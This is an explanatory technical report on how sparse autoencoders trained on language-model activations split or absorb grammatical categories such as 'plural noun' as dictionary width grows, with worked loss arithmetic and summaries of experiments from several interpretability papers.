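# Feature splitting and absorption of grammatical categories in growing sparse autoencoders

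## What a grammatical category looks like in a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, as a short list of active units from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to study how language models work because the units often match things people can name, such as text in Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge. One would also hope to find units for many grammatical properties. For example, a model that continues "the men in the park" with "are" rather than "is" must somewhere represent that "men" is plural.

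When a researcher increases the size of the dictionary, broad categories do not always stay intact. A unit that stands for plural nouns in a small dictionary may be replaced by several narrower units in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Or the unit may remain and fire on most plural nouns but not on a few, while units for those particular words carry the plural information. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this second outcome feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

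### From words to directions

A language model processes text as tokens, the pieces a tokenizer cuts it into. A common word such as "dogs" is usually one token, while a rare one such as "qubits" may be two or more. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that holds what the network has computed about the token so far. Part of that information comes from earlier words, so the vector for "deer" in "one deer" can differ from the vector for "deer" in "two deer".

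A common working assumption is that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with vectors of three numbers. If "noun" is (1, 0, 0), "singular" is (0, 1, 0) and "animal" is (0, 0, 1), then the word "dog" is their sum, (1, 1, 1), and each number corresponds to one property. But a network could use (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) for the same properties and, with matching changes elsewhere, behave identically. "Dog" would then be (8, 1.5, 7), and no single number in it would correspond to a property.

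Real networks look more like the latter case. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works if only a few properties are present at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions.

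### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number, $z_i$, for each unit of the dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a matrix of weights, the two $b$ terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one direction $d_i$ for each unit:

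$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, increases with the activations $z_i$ and so pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss has no term for grammar, meaning, or human labels. If a unit for plural nouns appears, it does so because it helps rebuild the vectors from few active units.

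The penalty removes some activations but also shrinks those that survive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. Two other variants, both defined in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), recur in the literature. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. BatchTopK applies the top-$k$ rule to a whole batch of tokens at once, so one token may use more units than another.

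A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its encoder weights and decoder direction. A feature is a property that the language model represents, which a latent may or may not match. Chanin and colleagues insist on this distinction, while Bricken and colleagues, like most of the earlier literature, call both features. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same small model, and Gao and colleagues reached 16 million on GPT-4. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which can be around 100 even at a width of a million. A lower L0 means a sparser description.

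### A latent as a detector

Suppose someone sees a latent fire on "dogs", "tables" and "ideas" and labels it "plural noun". They can check the label against large bodies of text that linguists have annotated by hand, treating the latent as a yes-or-no detector. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, follows the usual convention and counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

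Precision and recall measure how well a latent detects a category. Precision is the share of the tokens the latent fires on that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's tokens that the latent fires on. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 60 of them plural nouns, and a latent fires on 50 tokens, 48 of them plural nouns. Its precision is 48/50, or 0.96, and its recall is 48/60, or 0.80. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.87.

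A latent can fire mostly on one category and still miss some instances of it, and its precision depends on how strongly it fires. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. In a random sample of text, the latent missed all five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A second latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

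When a latent misses a member of its category, the activation vector may lack the information or may contain it in a form the latent does not detect. To find out which, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from human labels to identify the category from the activation vector. If the probe classifies "children" as a plural noun but the latent does not activate, the vector contains the information. The probe's weights also give a direction for "plural noun" to compare with the latents' decoder directions. A k-sparse probe is the same kind of classifier but uses only $k$ latents as input, and it measures how well a small group of latents identifies the category together.

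A good probe score is evidence that information is present, but it doesn't show how the model organises that information or whether the model uses it, as Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) stress in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. Testing use requires an intervention such as ablation, which sets a latent to zero, lets the rest of the network run, and measures the change in output, for example in the gap between the scores of "are" and "is". Solinsky and Pakhomov found, for example, that in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, more latents are active on plural nouns than affect the form of the verb when altered.

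### Three fates of "plural noun"

Three words will serve as a running example. "Dogs" is a common word with the regular ending, "children" is common and irregular, and "qubits" is rare and technical. ("Qubits" also shows that the choice of token matters. Bondielli and colleagues take the leftmost piece of a word to represent it. If the tokenizer cuts "qubits" into "qu" and "bits", the plural ending is on a piece that the model has not yet processed at that point, and no latent could mark the plural there except by guessing from context.)

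In a small dictionary, one latent might fire on all three words. In a larger dictionary, any of the patterns in the rows below could replace it. Each row lists the latents that fire on each word in an invented but typical case.

| Outcome in the larger dictionary | "dogs" | "children" | "qubits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The category survives | "plural noun" and "dog" | "plural noun" and "child" | "plural noun" and "qubit" |
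| Splitting | "plural animals" | "plural people" | "plural technical terms" |
| Absorption | "plural noun" and "dog" | "children" only | "plural noun" and "qubit" |

If the category stays intact, the extra latents represent other properties and the "plural noun" latent keeps its precision and recall. Someone who wants to read grammar off the dictionary would hope for this result.

Under splitting, no single latent has good recall for plural nouns, but the group does. The latents can divide the category by meaning, as in the table, by individual word, or by context. For example, Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred latents in one of their larger dictionaries that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Chanin and colleagues do not regard splitting as a problem in itself, since each latent still follows a describable rule and the latents can be recombined. A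 k-sparse probe shows the effect of recombining them, because its score jumps when it can use another one.

Absorption leaves a latent that seems to represent a general category but has exceptions that are hard to predict. The reconstruction can still include the plural when the "plural noun" latent is off. Suppose the activation vector for "children" is $p + c$, where $p$ is the plural-noun direction and $c$ is whatever else distinguishes the word. A dictionary can reconstruct this vector from two active latents, one that adds $p$ and one that adds $c$. It can also use a single latent whose decoder direction is $p + c$, provided that the encoder keeps the "plural noun" latent off for this word. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses fewer active latents, so its training loss is lower.

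Absorption affects both halves of the SAE. The encoder of the general latent excludes a case that its label covers, and the decoder direction of a specific latent contains the general direction. Without the decoder evidence, a gap in recall is only weak evidence of absorption. The Arabic latent that missed "al-" may be a case of absorption, or the category may have split, with another latent covering "al-". To tell which, one would have to check whether the decoder direction of the latent that fires on "al-" contains the general one.

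Measures that work for splitting can be misleading for absorption. Bondielli and colleagues score a group of latents by coverage, the share of a category's tokens on which at least one latent in the group fires. In the absorption row, the pair "plural noun" and "children" covers all three words, as would a pair that had split the category cleanly. Coverage also ignores false alarms, so a latent that fires on every token would score 100% for plural nouns. The boundary between splitting and absorption is also blurry. If every plural noun acquired its own latent containing the plural direction, the general latent would never fire, and the result would be splitting by word. Absorption is a distinct problem because a general latent remains in the dictionary, and people will trust its label even though it misses some plural nouns.

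### Why the gaps are easy to miss

The standard way to label a latent is to collect the text on which it fires most strongly and look for what the examples share. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that these examples don't show where a latent fails to fire. If a "plural noun" latent misses "children", its top examples would still be correct ones like "dogs", "tables" and "ideas", and wouldn't reveal the gap.

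The absence of "children" would not look odd either. If the word makes up one in a hundred plural nouns in a body of text, a sample of 20 random firings from a plural-noun latent with no gap would still omit it about 82% of the time. Looking at the latent for "children" doesn't reveal the gap, because its top examples all contain "children" and the obvious label is the word itself. Chanin and colleagues found the same arrangement in their work on spelling, where a latent for words beginning with "s" did not fire on "short".

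Finding where a latent fails to fire requires texts on which it should fire. Tian and colleagues had a language model write ten new texts similar to each latent's own examples, and they call the share that activated the latent its sensitivity. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of how well a description fits a latent. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures do not seem to come from poor texts, because human raters judged 79% of a sample of the texts that had failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

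Those 82 are only about 6% of the well-described latents, but the test can miss gaps in a latent's coverage of a grammatical category. Ten texts containing plural nouns might include "children" once, so a latent that fails to fire on that word would lose only a tenth of its score. Sensitivity is also measured against the latent's own examples, so a latent that fires on every "dogs" and on no other word scores perfectly but has almost no recall for plural nouns. Grammar is a useful test case because human labels for its categories avoid both problems.

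### Categories that nest, but not strictly

Absorption depends on features being nested. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent of another, its child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "plural noun" is a parent of the feature for the word "children", and "noun" is a parent of "plural noun".

Many English word forms belong to more than one grammatical category. "Houses" is a plural noun in "the houses are old" and a verb in "the barn houses two tractors". A latent that fired on every "houses" and always added the plural-noun direction would reconstruct the verb poorly, and training penalizes that error. A larger dictionary might instead give the noun and the verb separate latents, since their activation vectors differ with context. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents may merge as well as split from one dictionary width to the next, in a structure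 "more complex than a tree".

When a specific feature usually, but not always, occurs with a general one, absorption is weaker but still present. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data in which the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent had an activation of 1.00 when the general feature occurred by itself, but only 0.67 when both features were present. They call this partial absorption. A detector that counts any activation above zero as a hit would give that latent full recall despite the one-third drop in activation.

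## Why sparsity rewards absorbing a general category

Absorption lowers the training loss because one merged latent can do the work of two. Simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### The price of "dogs"

Let the vector for "dogs" be $p + w$, where $p$ is again the plural-noun direction and $w$ is the rest. Suppose that $p$ and $w$ are at right angles and that both have length 1, as does every decoder direction. SAE training usually fixes the length of the decoder directions because otherwise the network could lower the L1 penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match.

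Separate latents for $p$ and $w$ must each have an activation of 1 to reconstruct $p + w$, for a total activation of 2 across two active latents. A merged latent along $(p + w)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Merging therefore reduces L1 by 0.59 and the number of active latents by one every time the word occurs.

The "plural noun" latent then has to stay off. If it fired on "dogs" as it does on other plurals, the decoder would add $p$ twice.

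| How the dictionary codes "dogs" | "Plural noun" latent | "Dogs" latent | L1 | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half merged | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged, general latent still on | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 2 | 1 |

The encoder can produce this exception precisely. If the "plural noun" latent has encoder weights $p - w$, its activation for "dogs" is $(p - w)\cdot(p + w) = 1 - 1 = 0$. For "tables", whose own direction $t$ is at right angles to the others, it is $(p - w)\cdot(p + t) = 1$. The negative weight on $w$ affects only "dogs", so the latent keeps full recall on every other plural noun. The merged latent can use encoder weights $\sqrt{2}\,w$, which detect only the word, although its decoder writes both the word and the plural.

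Training changes weights in small steps, so the half-merged row matters. Suppose the "dogs" latent has taken over a fraction $\delta$ of the plural direction, so its decoder points along $w + \delta p$ and the general latent supplies the remaining $1 - \delta$. The L1 penalty is $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2} + 1 - \delta$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss. A penalty on the number of active latents is also lowest at full absorption, but it doesn't fall along the way, because the count stays at two until the general latent switches off completely.

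### Four features in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activation vectors of 50 numbers from four features with orthogonal directions of length 1. The first feature was present in 25% of the vectors and the other three in 5% each, always with strength 1. They then used 100 million of these vectors to train an SAE with exactly four latents and an L1 penalty.

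When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per feature. The first two features still occurred together in about 1.25% of the vectors. But the first feature was absent from three quarters of the vectors that contained the second, and a merged latent would have added the wrong direction to all of those.

Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature occur only when the first was present, as a plural word form occurs only where there is a plural noun. They changed nothing else, so the second feature still occurred in 5% of vectors. The latent for the first feature kept the right decoder direction but did not fire when the second feature was present. The second latent's decoder became the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features cleanly.

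The general feature occurs alone in 20% of the vectors and with the specific one in 5%. The average L1 is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 with separate latents and 0.20 + 1.41 × 0.05 = 0.27 with the merged arrangement. Merging therefore lowers L1 by about a tenth, but the general latent loses a fifth of its recall, and its precision stays at 100%.

### The proof

Chanin and colleagues also give an analytical proof. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 they define an SAE in which the general latent has encoder weights $p - \delta w$ and the specific latent has the decoder direction $w + \delta p$. They work through the possible inputs (neither feature, the general one alone, or both) and find that the reconstruction is exact at every $\delta$. Only the sparsity cost changes. If a share $a$ of the vectors contains both features and a share $b$ contains the general one alone, the expected cost is

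$$a(2 - \delta) + b.$$

The loss falls by $a$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so it is lowest at full absorption whenever $a$ is above zero. If the word is rare, the reduction is smaller but still positive.

The decoder direction $w + \delta p$ in this proof is not normalized to length 1. At full absorption its length is 1.41, which is why the saving in the proof is 1 per occurrence instead of the 0.59 calculated above. With decoder directions of length 1, the cost becomes $a(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}) + b$. This cost also falls as $\delta$ increases to 1, so the conclusion holds with a smaller saving.

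A more serious limit is that the proof compares only the SAEs in this one family. It does not rule out a better arrangement outside the family, or show that training ends up at $\delta = 1$. The evidence for that is the four-feature experiment, which uses the same fixed strengths and orthogonal directions as the proof.

### When the plural varies in strength, or is sometimes absent

Features in a real model probably vary in strength, and a merged latent can only add its two directions in a fixed ratio. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a variance of 0.1 in the strength of the general feature. When both features had strength 1.00, the specific latent activated at 1.27 and the general latent at 0.22. When the general feature's strength was 0.90, the general latent's activation fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 the latent was off.

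These numbers fit a simple explanation. An activation of 1.27 on a decoder direction of length 1 supplies the specific feature at strength 1 and the general feature at about 0.78, and the general latent supplies any of the general feature that is still missing. By analogy, a "plural noun" latent might fire weakly on "dogs" in one sentence and not at all in another, depending on how strongly the model represents the plural.

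The implication can also fail, as when "houses" is a verb, and a merged latent then adds a plural that isn't there. For small $\delta$, however, the L1 saving is proportional to $\delta$ while the squared error is proportional to $\delta^2$, so a little absorption lowers the loss even when the implication often fails. The best amount of absorption rises with the penalty $\lambda$ and with the share of cases in which the features occur together.

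In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with 95% co-occurrence, where the general latent's activation fell to 0.67, the specific latent had an activation of 1.05 when both features were present and 0.95 when its own feature occurred alone. All three values match what we would expect if the specific latent had absorbed one third of the general direction ($\delta = 1/3$). If the latent for "houses" behaved the same way, it would add about a third of the plural direction to the reconstruction whenever "houses" was used as a verb.

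A penalty that counts active latents gives a sharper cut-off. Let $q$ be the share of a word's occurrences in which the general feature is present, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty for each active latent. A fully merged latent reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ on each of those occurrences, but leaves a squared error of at least 1/2 on each of the others. Merging can therefore lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above $(1 - q)/(2q)$, which is 0.026 for $q = 0.95$ and 0.5 for $q = 0.5$. Words that are almost always plural nouns would be absorbed first, and words that are nouns half the time would mostly not be absorbed.

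TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, only a budget of active latents. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on twelve artificial features with a budget of two latents per vector and also found clear absorption. The parent feature occurred in 40% of vectors, the child in 60% of those, and the ten others in 15% each. That makes 2.14 active features on average, slightly more than the budget. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the average number of active latents falls to 1.90, which is within the budget. Absorption therefore frees a place for another latent, so a budget with spare places should weaken the incentive to absorb.

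### Which words go first as the dictionary grows

The calculation so far assumes that "dogs" has its own latent. In a small dictionary it probably doesn't, and the SAE then leaves $w$ out of the reconstruction, which adds a squared error of 1 each time the word occurs. A new latent for "dogs" removes that error, and if it also absorbs the plural, it adds only 0.41 to the L1 penalty. The total reduction in loss is proportional to how often the word occurs, so wider dictionaries should give latents to frequent words first, and those latents should absorb the plural. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that the strength of the plural varies little within a word.

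Suppose, for illustration, that English had 10,000 plural nouns and that their frequencies followed Zipf's law, so that the second most common occurred half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If the ten most common nouns each had an absorbing latent, the "plural noun" latent would miss 30% of plural tokens. With a hundred such nouns it would miss 53%, and with a thousand, 76%, though it would still cover 90% of the distinct nouns. A researcher who tested it on a vocabulary list would therefore think it nearly complete, even though it would miss most plural nouns in running text.

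No direct test of this order has turned up. In real models, Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in wider dictionaries, but they broke the rates down by letter, not by the frequency of the absorbed words. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested a related claim in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They then checked which latents of a smaller SAE persist, meaning that they have a close match in every larger one. Frequent latents persisted more often. At widths of 16,384 to 65,536, when one persistent and one non-persistent latent were picked at random, the persistent one was more frequent 80% to 92% of the time. This supports the idea that frequency governs which directions a dictionary holds, but it doesn't show that frequent words absorb their category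 first. Frequency also favors keeping the category's own direction, since "plural noun" is more frequent than any single plural noun.

An SAE can also use extra latents for combinations of features where neither feature implies the other. Till (2024) made this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, before Chanin and colleagues named absorption. He imagined an SAE with three latents for two frequent features and a rare one. The SAE might learn the two frequent features and their combination, and leave out the rare feature.

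By the same arithmetic, with $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the two features occur together, and a latent for the rare feature lowers it by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The combination's latent therefore reduces the total loss more if the combination is more than about fifteen times as frequent as the rare feature. In grammar, "dog" (the animal, one or many) and "plural" are separate features, but "dogs" may be common enough that the autoencoder learns a latent for it before it learns one for some rare property.

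Till argued that widening the dictionary might not add a latent for the rare feature, because the extra latents might instead represent the same combination in other proportions, or narrower combinations. He read Bricken and colleagues' splitting results this way. The model might have one feature for the word "the" and another for mathematical prose, and the many latents for "the" in particular contexts might be combinations of such features. One commenter on the essay observed that an unlimited dictionary reaches perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity together. It could do this with a separate latent for every vector, without representing any general category.

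Till proposed penalizing overlapping decoder directions as a check, since the penalty should reduce reconstruction quality only slightly if the underlying directions are close to orthogonal. A commenter tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. The drop is small, but the commenter called the trial quick and dirty and did not test whether the general categories came back.

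### When several words are active at once

In the preprint *HiPACE* (September 2026), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ask when the loss is lower for the opposite outcome, in which the shared direction survives and the specific ones disappear. In their model, a family has a parent direction $v$ of length 1, and each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The remainders $r_i$ have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another and to $v$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. If $k$ children are active, the vector is the sum of their directions, so it contains $v$ with strength $k$.

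The penalty $\lambda$ is again the price of one active latent. Coding each child with its own latent costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Coding the whole vector with a single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ but loses every remainder, so the total is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

A summary saves more when more children are active. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary falls from 0.5 for two active children to 0.375 for three and 0.28 for ten.

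Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption because the parent takes in the children. This report follows Chanin and colleagues in using the term for the reverse, where a specific latent takes over the general direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and state that their theorem does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measure. They attribute those gaps to the dynamics of the L1 penalty, but this is hard to reconcile with the BatchTopK experiment, which used no L1 penalty.

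For grammar the important case is $k = 1$, because a token is normally one word. The formula would divide by zero there, but the losses can be compared directly. A latent for the word gives a loss of $\lambda$, and a latent for the parent alone gives $\lambda + \alpha^2$, which is never lower for any penalty $\lambda$. The latent for the word is the merged latent from the "dogs" calculation. It points along $v + \alpha r_i$, so it already includes the shared direction.

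| Coding of the active words | Cost, one word | Cost, three words |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per word, each including the shared direction | $\lambda$ | $3\lambda$ |
| The shared direction alone | $\lambda + \alpha^2$ | $\lambda + 3\alpha^2$ |
| The shared direction plus a latent for each remainder | $2\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |

The theorem's two options do not include the arrangement in the bottom row, but its active latents can be counted in the same way. Someone looking for grammatical categories would want this arrangement, but it always uses one more active latent than coding by word. The table leaves out the size of the dictionary, though. Coding by word needs a latent for every word, and a narrow SAE has too few. A general latent can survive in a narrow SAE because the words have no latents of their own.

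Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary on artificial data in 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. The observed crossover was within 5.3% of the prediction in every case. This test compares the two costs on sampled vectors, so it confirms the algebra but not the behaviour of a trained SAE. When they trained TopK autoencoders, the results matched the prediction to within one step of the budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary held a parent latent alongside latents for the remainders.

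They tested this on a real model, Pythia-160m, with a public SAE and noun families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning (for example, "fruit" above "apple" and "banana"). For each family they measured how much better the decoder directions matched the parent than the children, and correlated this gap with the estimated boundary, holding family size constant. On 50 families the correlation was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. With the method frozen, it was −0.61 and −0.91 on new families. Random groupings of words did not reproduce the correlation.

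This is weaker support for the formula than it looks. The estimate uses the number of children in the family instead of the number active at once, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a modelling choice. When family size is held constant, the estimated boundary varies only with $\alpha^2$. The correlation therefore indicates that parents stand out less in families whose members differ more, but it does not test the factor $k/(k-1)$. Their preregistered test had also failed. It predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the boundary and how often one latent dominated a family, but the result was +0.41. They traced this to an effect of family size, then developed the later measure on separate families from those in the final test.

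### A theory in which the category comes back

The theory that Peng and colleagues were testing gives a more hopeful prediction. They assume that a model's vectors are sums of "atomic" features, of which at most $K$ are active at a time, and they prove that SAEs of growing width recover a growing list of the most frequent ones. A further theorem covers nested features, in families of one parent and two children where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If an SAE is wide enough and its reconstruction error is low enough, it has one latent that fires with the parent, whichever child is active, and one latent for each child.

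This is consistent with the proof of absorption because the two results rest on different assumptions. The theorem allows the SAE as many active latents as there are active features and does not penalize using them, so merging has no benefit. It also lets the strengths of parent and child vary freely, so the child can be stronger than the parent. An absorbing latent adds the parent direction in proportion to the strength of the child. When the child is strong and the parent weak, it adds too much, and the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because activations are never negative. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the two strengths are always equal, so this problem does not arise.

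Peng and colleagues use pets to illustrate what happens as a dictionary grows. An SAE with one latent for pets learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on pets in general. It needs three latents to separate "pet", "dog" and "cat". A general latent should therefore disappear at middle widths and return at larger ones.

One example comes from latents for words beginning with "a". At width 512, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At width 2,048, the best "a" latent still fired on every "ah" word but on only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other three groups, because separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the "a" direction. At width 131,072, a general "a" latent again fired on at least 93% of the words in every group.

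However, the number of active latents also rose with width, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, which agrees with the BatchTopK arithmetic above.

The similarity between sibling latents supports the same conclusion. If two latents had each fully absorbed the same parent, their cosine similarity would be 0.5, because the parent's direction would make up half of each latent's squared length. Among the latents for words beginning with "a" plus a second letter, the median similarity was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072, where the limit was again looser.

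How far this applies to grammar is uncertain. The theorem's guarantee weakens as the rarest child becomes a smaller part of its family, and "plural noun" has thousands of children, some as rare as "qubits". Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more features than their general theorem guarantees, so the theory may hold well beyond what they can prove. But their tests used vectors that represent whole texts. A "plural noun" latent would have to appear in a language model's internal activations, which they name as a natural next place to test the theory.

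## What changes when the same activations get a larger dictionary

The most direct way to see the effect of dictionary width is to train SAEs of several widths on the same activations and match their latents. Bricken and colleagues did this on a one-layer language model with dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, and they needed a rule for deciding which latents belong together.

### Base64 and "the"

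For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. They linked the pair if that value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph of links small enough to draw.

Taking the larger of the two similarities lets a narrow latent match a broad one. Suppose a "plural noun" latent in the small dictionary fires equally strongly on every plural noun, and a latent in the larger dictionary fires only on "dogs", which makes up 1% of plural nouns. The similarity is 1 on the tokens where the narrow latent fires, because both activations are constant there, but only 0.1 on the tokens where the broad one fires. The rule therefore links the two latents whether the larger dictionary has split plural nouns by word or has kept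 a "plural noun" latent that doesn't fire on "dogs".

Bricken and colleagues' clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. At width 512, one latent seems to fire on all base64 text. At 4,096, three latents together fire on about the same tokens. One fires more on letters and another more on digits. The third looked arbitrary until they noticed that the strings it fired on decode to ordinary text. At 16,384, many more latents fire on base64.

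The example closest to grammar is a latent at width 512 for "the" in mathematical prose. It raises the scores of "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" as the next word. It also fires, less strongly, on words such as "this" and "special" that a noun phrase can follow, so it partly represents a grammatical position. At width 16,384, separate latents cover different subjects. One for machine learning favors "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology favors "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory favors "gauge" and "Lagrangian". The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a". These are selected examples, so they show that a function word can split by topic but not how often that happens.

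### Inserting latents into a smaller dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tried to measure how much of a larger dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on the vectors that enter layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using the same L1 penalty for each. As width increased, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The larger dictionaries therefore describe each token more accurately with about the same number of latents.

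"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" classifies each latent of the larger SAE by finding the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity is above 0.7, the paper calls the latent a reconstruction latent, meaning it is the same as a latent in the smaller SAE or a finer version of one. Otherwise it calls the latent novel. The paper checks this classification by stitching, which adds a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and includes its contribution in the output. If the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error should fall. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the output includes it twice and the error should rise.

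In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work, Bussmann and Leask give the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents.

| Class by cosine similarity | Error falls on insertion | Error rises on insertion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (0.7 or below) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By these counts, 43% of the larger dictionary's latents are novel, although the introduction to the same account gives about 35%. The similarity class and the insertion test give different results for 310 latents, a fifth of the total. Inserting all 657 novel latents into the smaller SAE together lowered its error by almost 10%.

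Training varies, so some latents would fail to match even without a change in width. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents match between SAEs of the same width, which leaves about 6% unmatched, far less than 43%. EleutherAI points out that different patterns of absorption can give similar losses, so two SAEs can learn different latents from the same activations. How often this happens may depend on the type of SAE, so the 6% baseline may not hold for other types.

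A latent for the preposition "with" is nearly the same at both widths (similarity 0.99). A latent for the phrase "make sure" has no counterpart at width 768, where the closest latent, for "suggest", "note" and "report", has a similarity of only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

Leask and colleagues also replaced whole groups of matching latents with their finer versions. Most swaps raised the error, but nearly all lowered L0. The finer versions therefore seem to exist mainly because they reduce the number of active latents, as expected from the arithmetic of absorption.

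Some latents in the larger dictionary matched several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues interpret these as combinations of the kind Till described, such as a single latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported such combinations in artificial data.

### Where an absorbing latent would land

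The 0.7 threshold is close to the point where inserting a latent for "dogs" switches from increasing the smaller SAE's error to reducing it. Suppose the vector for "dogs" contains the plural direction $p$ at strength $a$ and the word's own direction $w$ at strength $b$. The smaller SAE has a "plural noun" latent but none for "dogs", so it reconstructs $a\,p$ and leaves a squared error of $b^2$. Inserting an absorbing latent adds $a\,p + b\,w$. The output then contains the plural component twice and the squared error becomes $a^2$, so insertion reduces the error only if $b$ is larger than $a$.

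The cosine similarity between the absorbing latent and the "plural noun" latent is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}},$$

which is below 0.71 in exactly the same case. This is a possible reason why the insertion test and a cutoff of 0.7 agree as often as they do. It also means that an absorbing "dogs" latent counts as novel whenever the word contributes more to the vector than the plural does. The class is then correct about the word, but the latent also contains a copy of a category that the smaller dictionary already had. Neither the similarity class nor the insertion test would reveal that copy.

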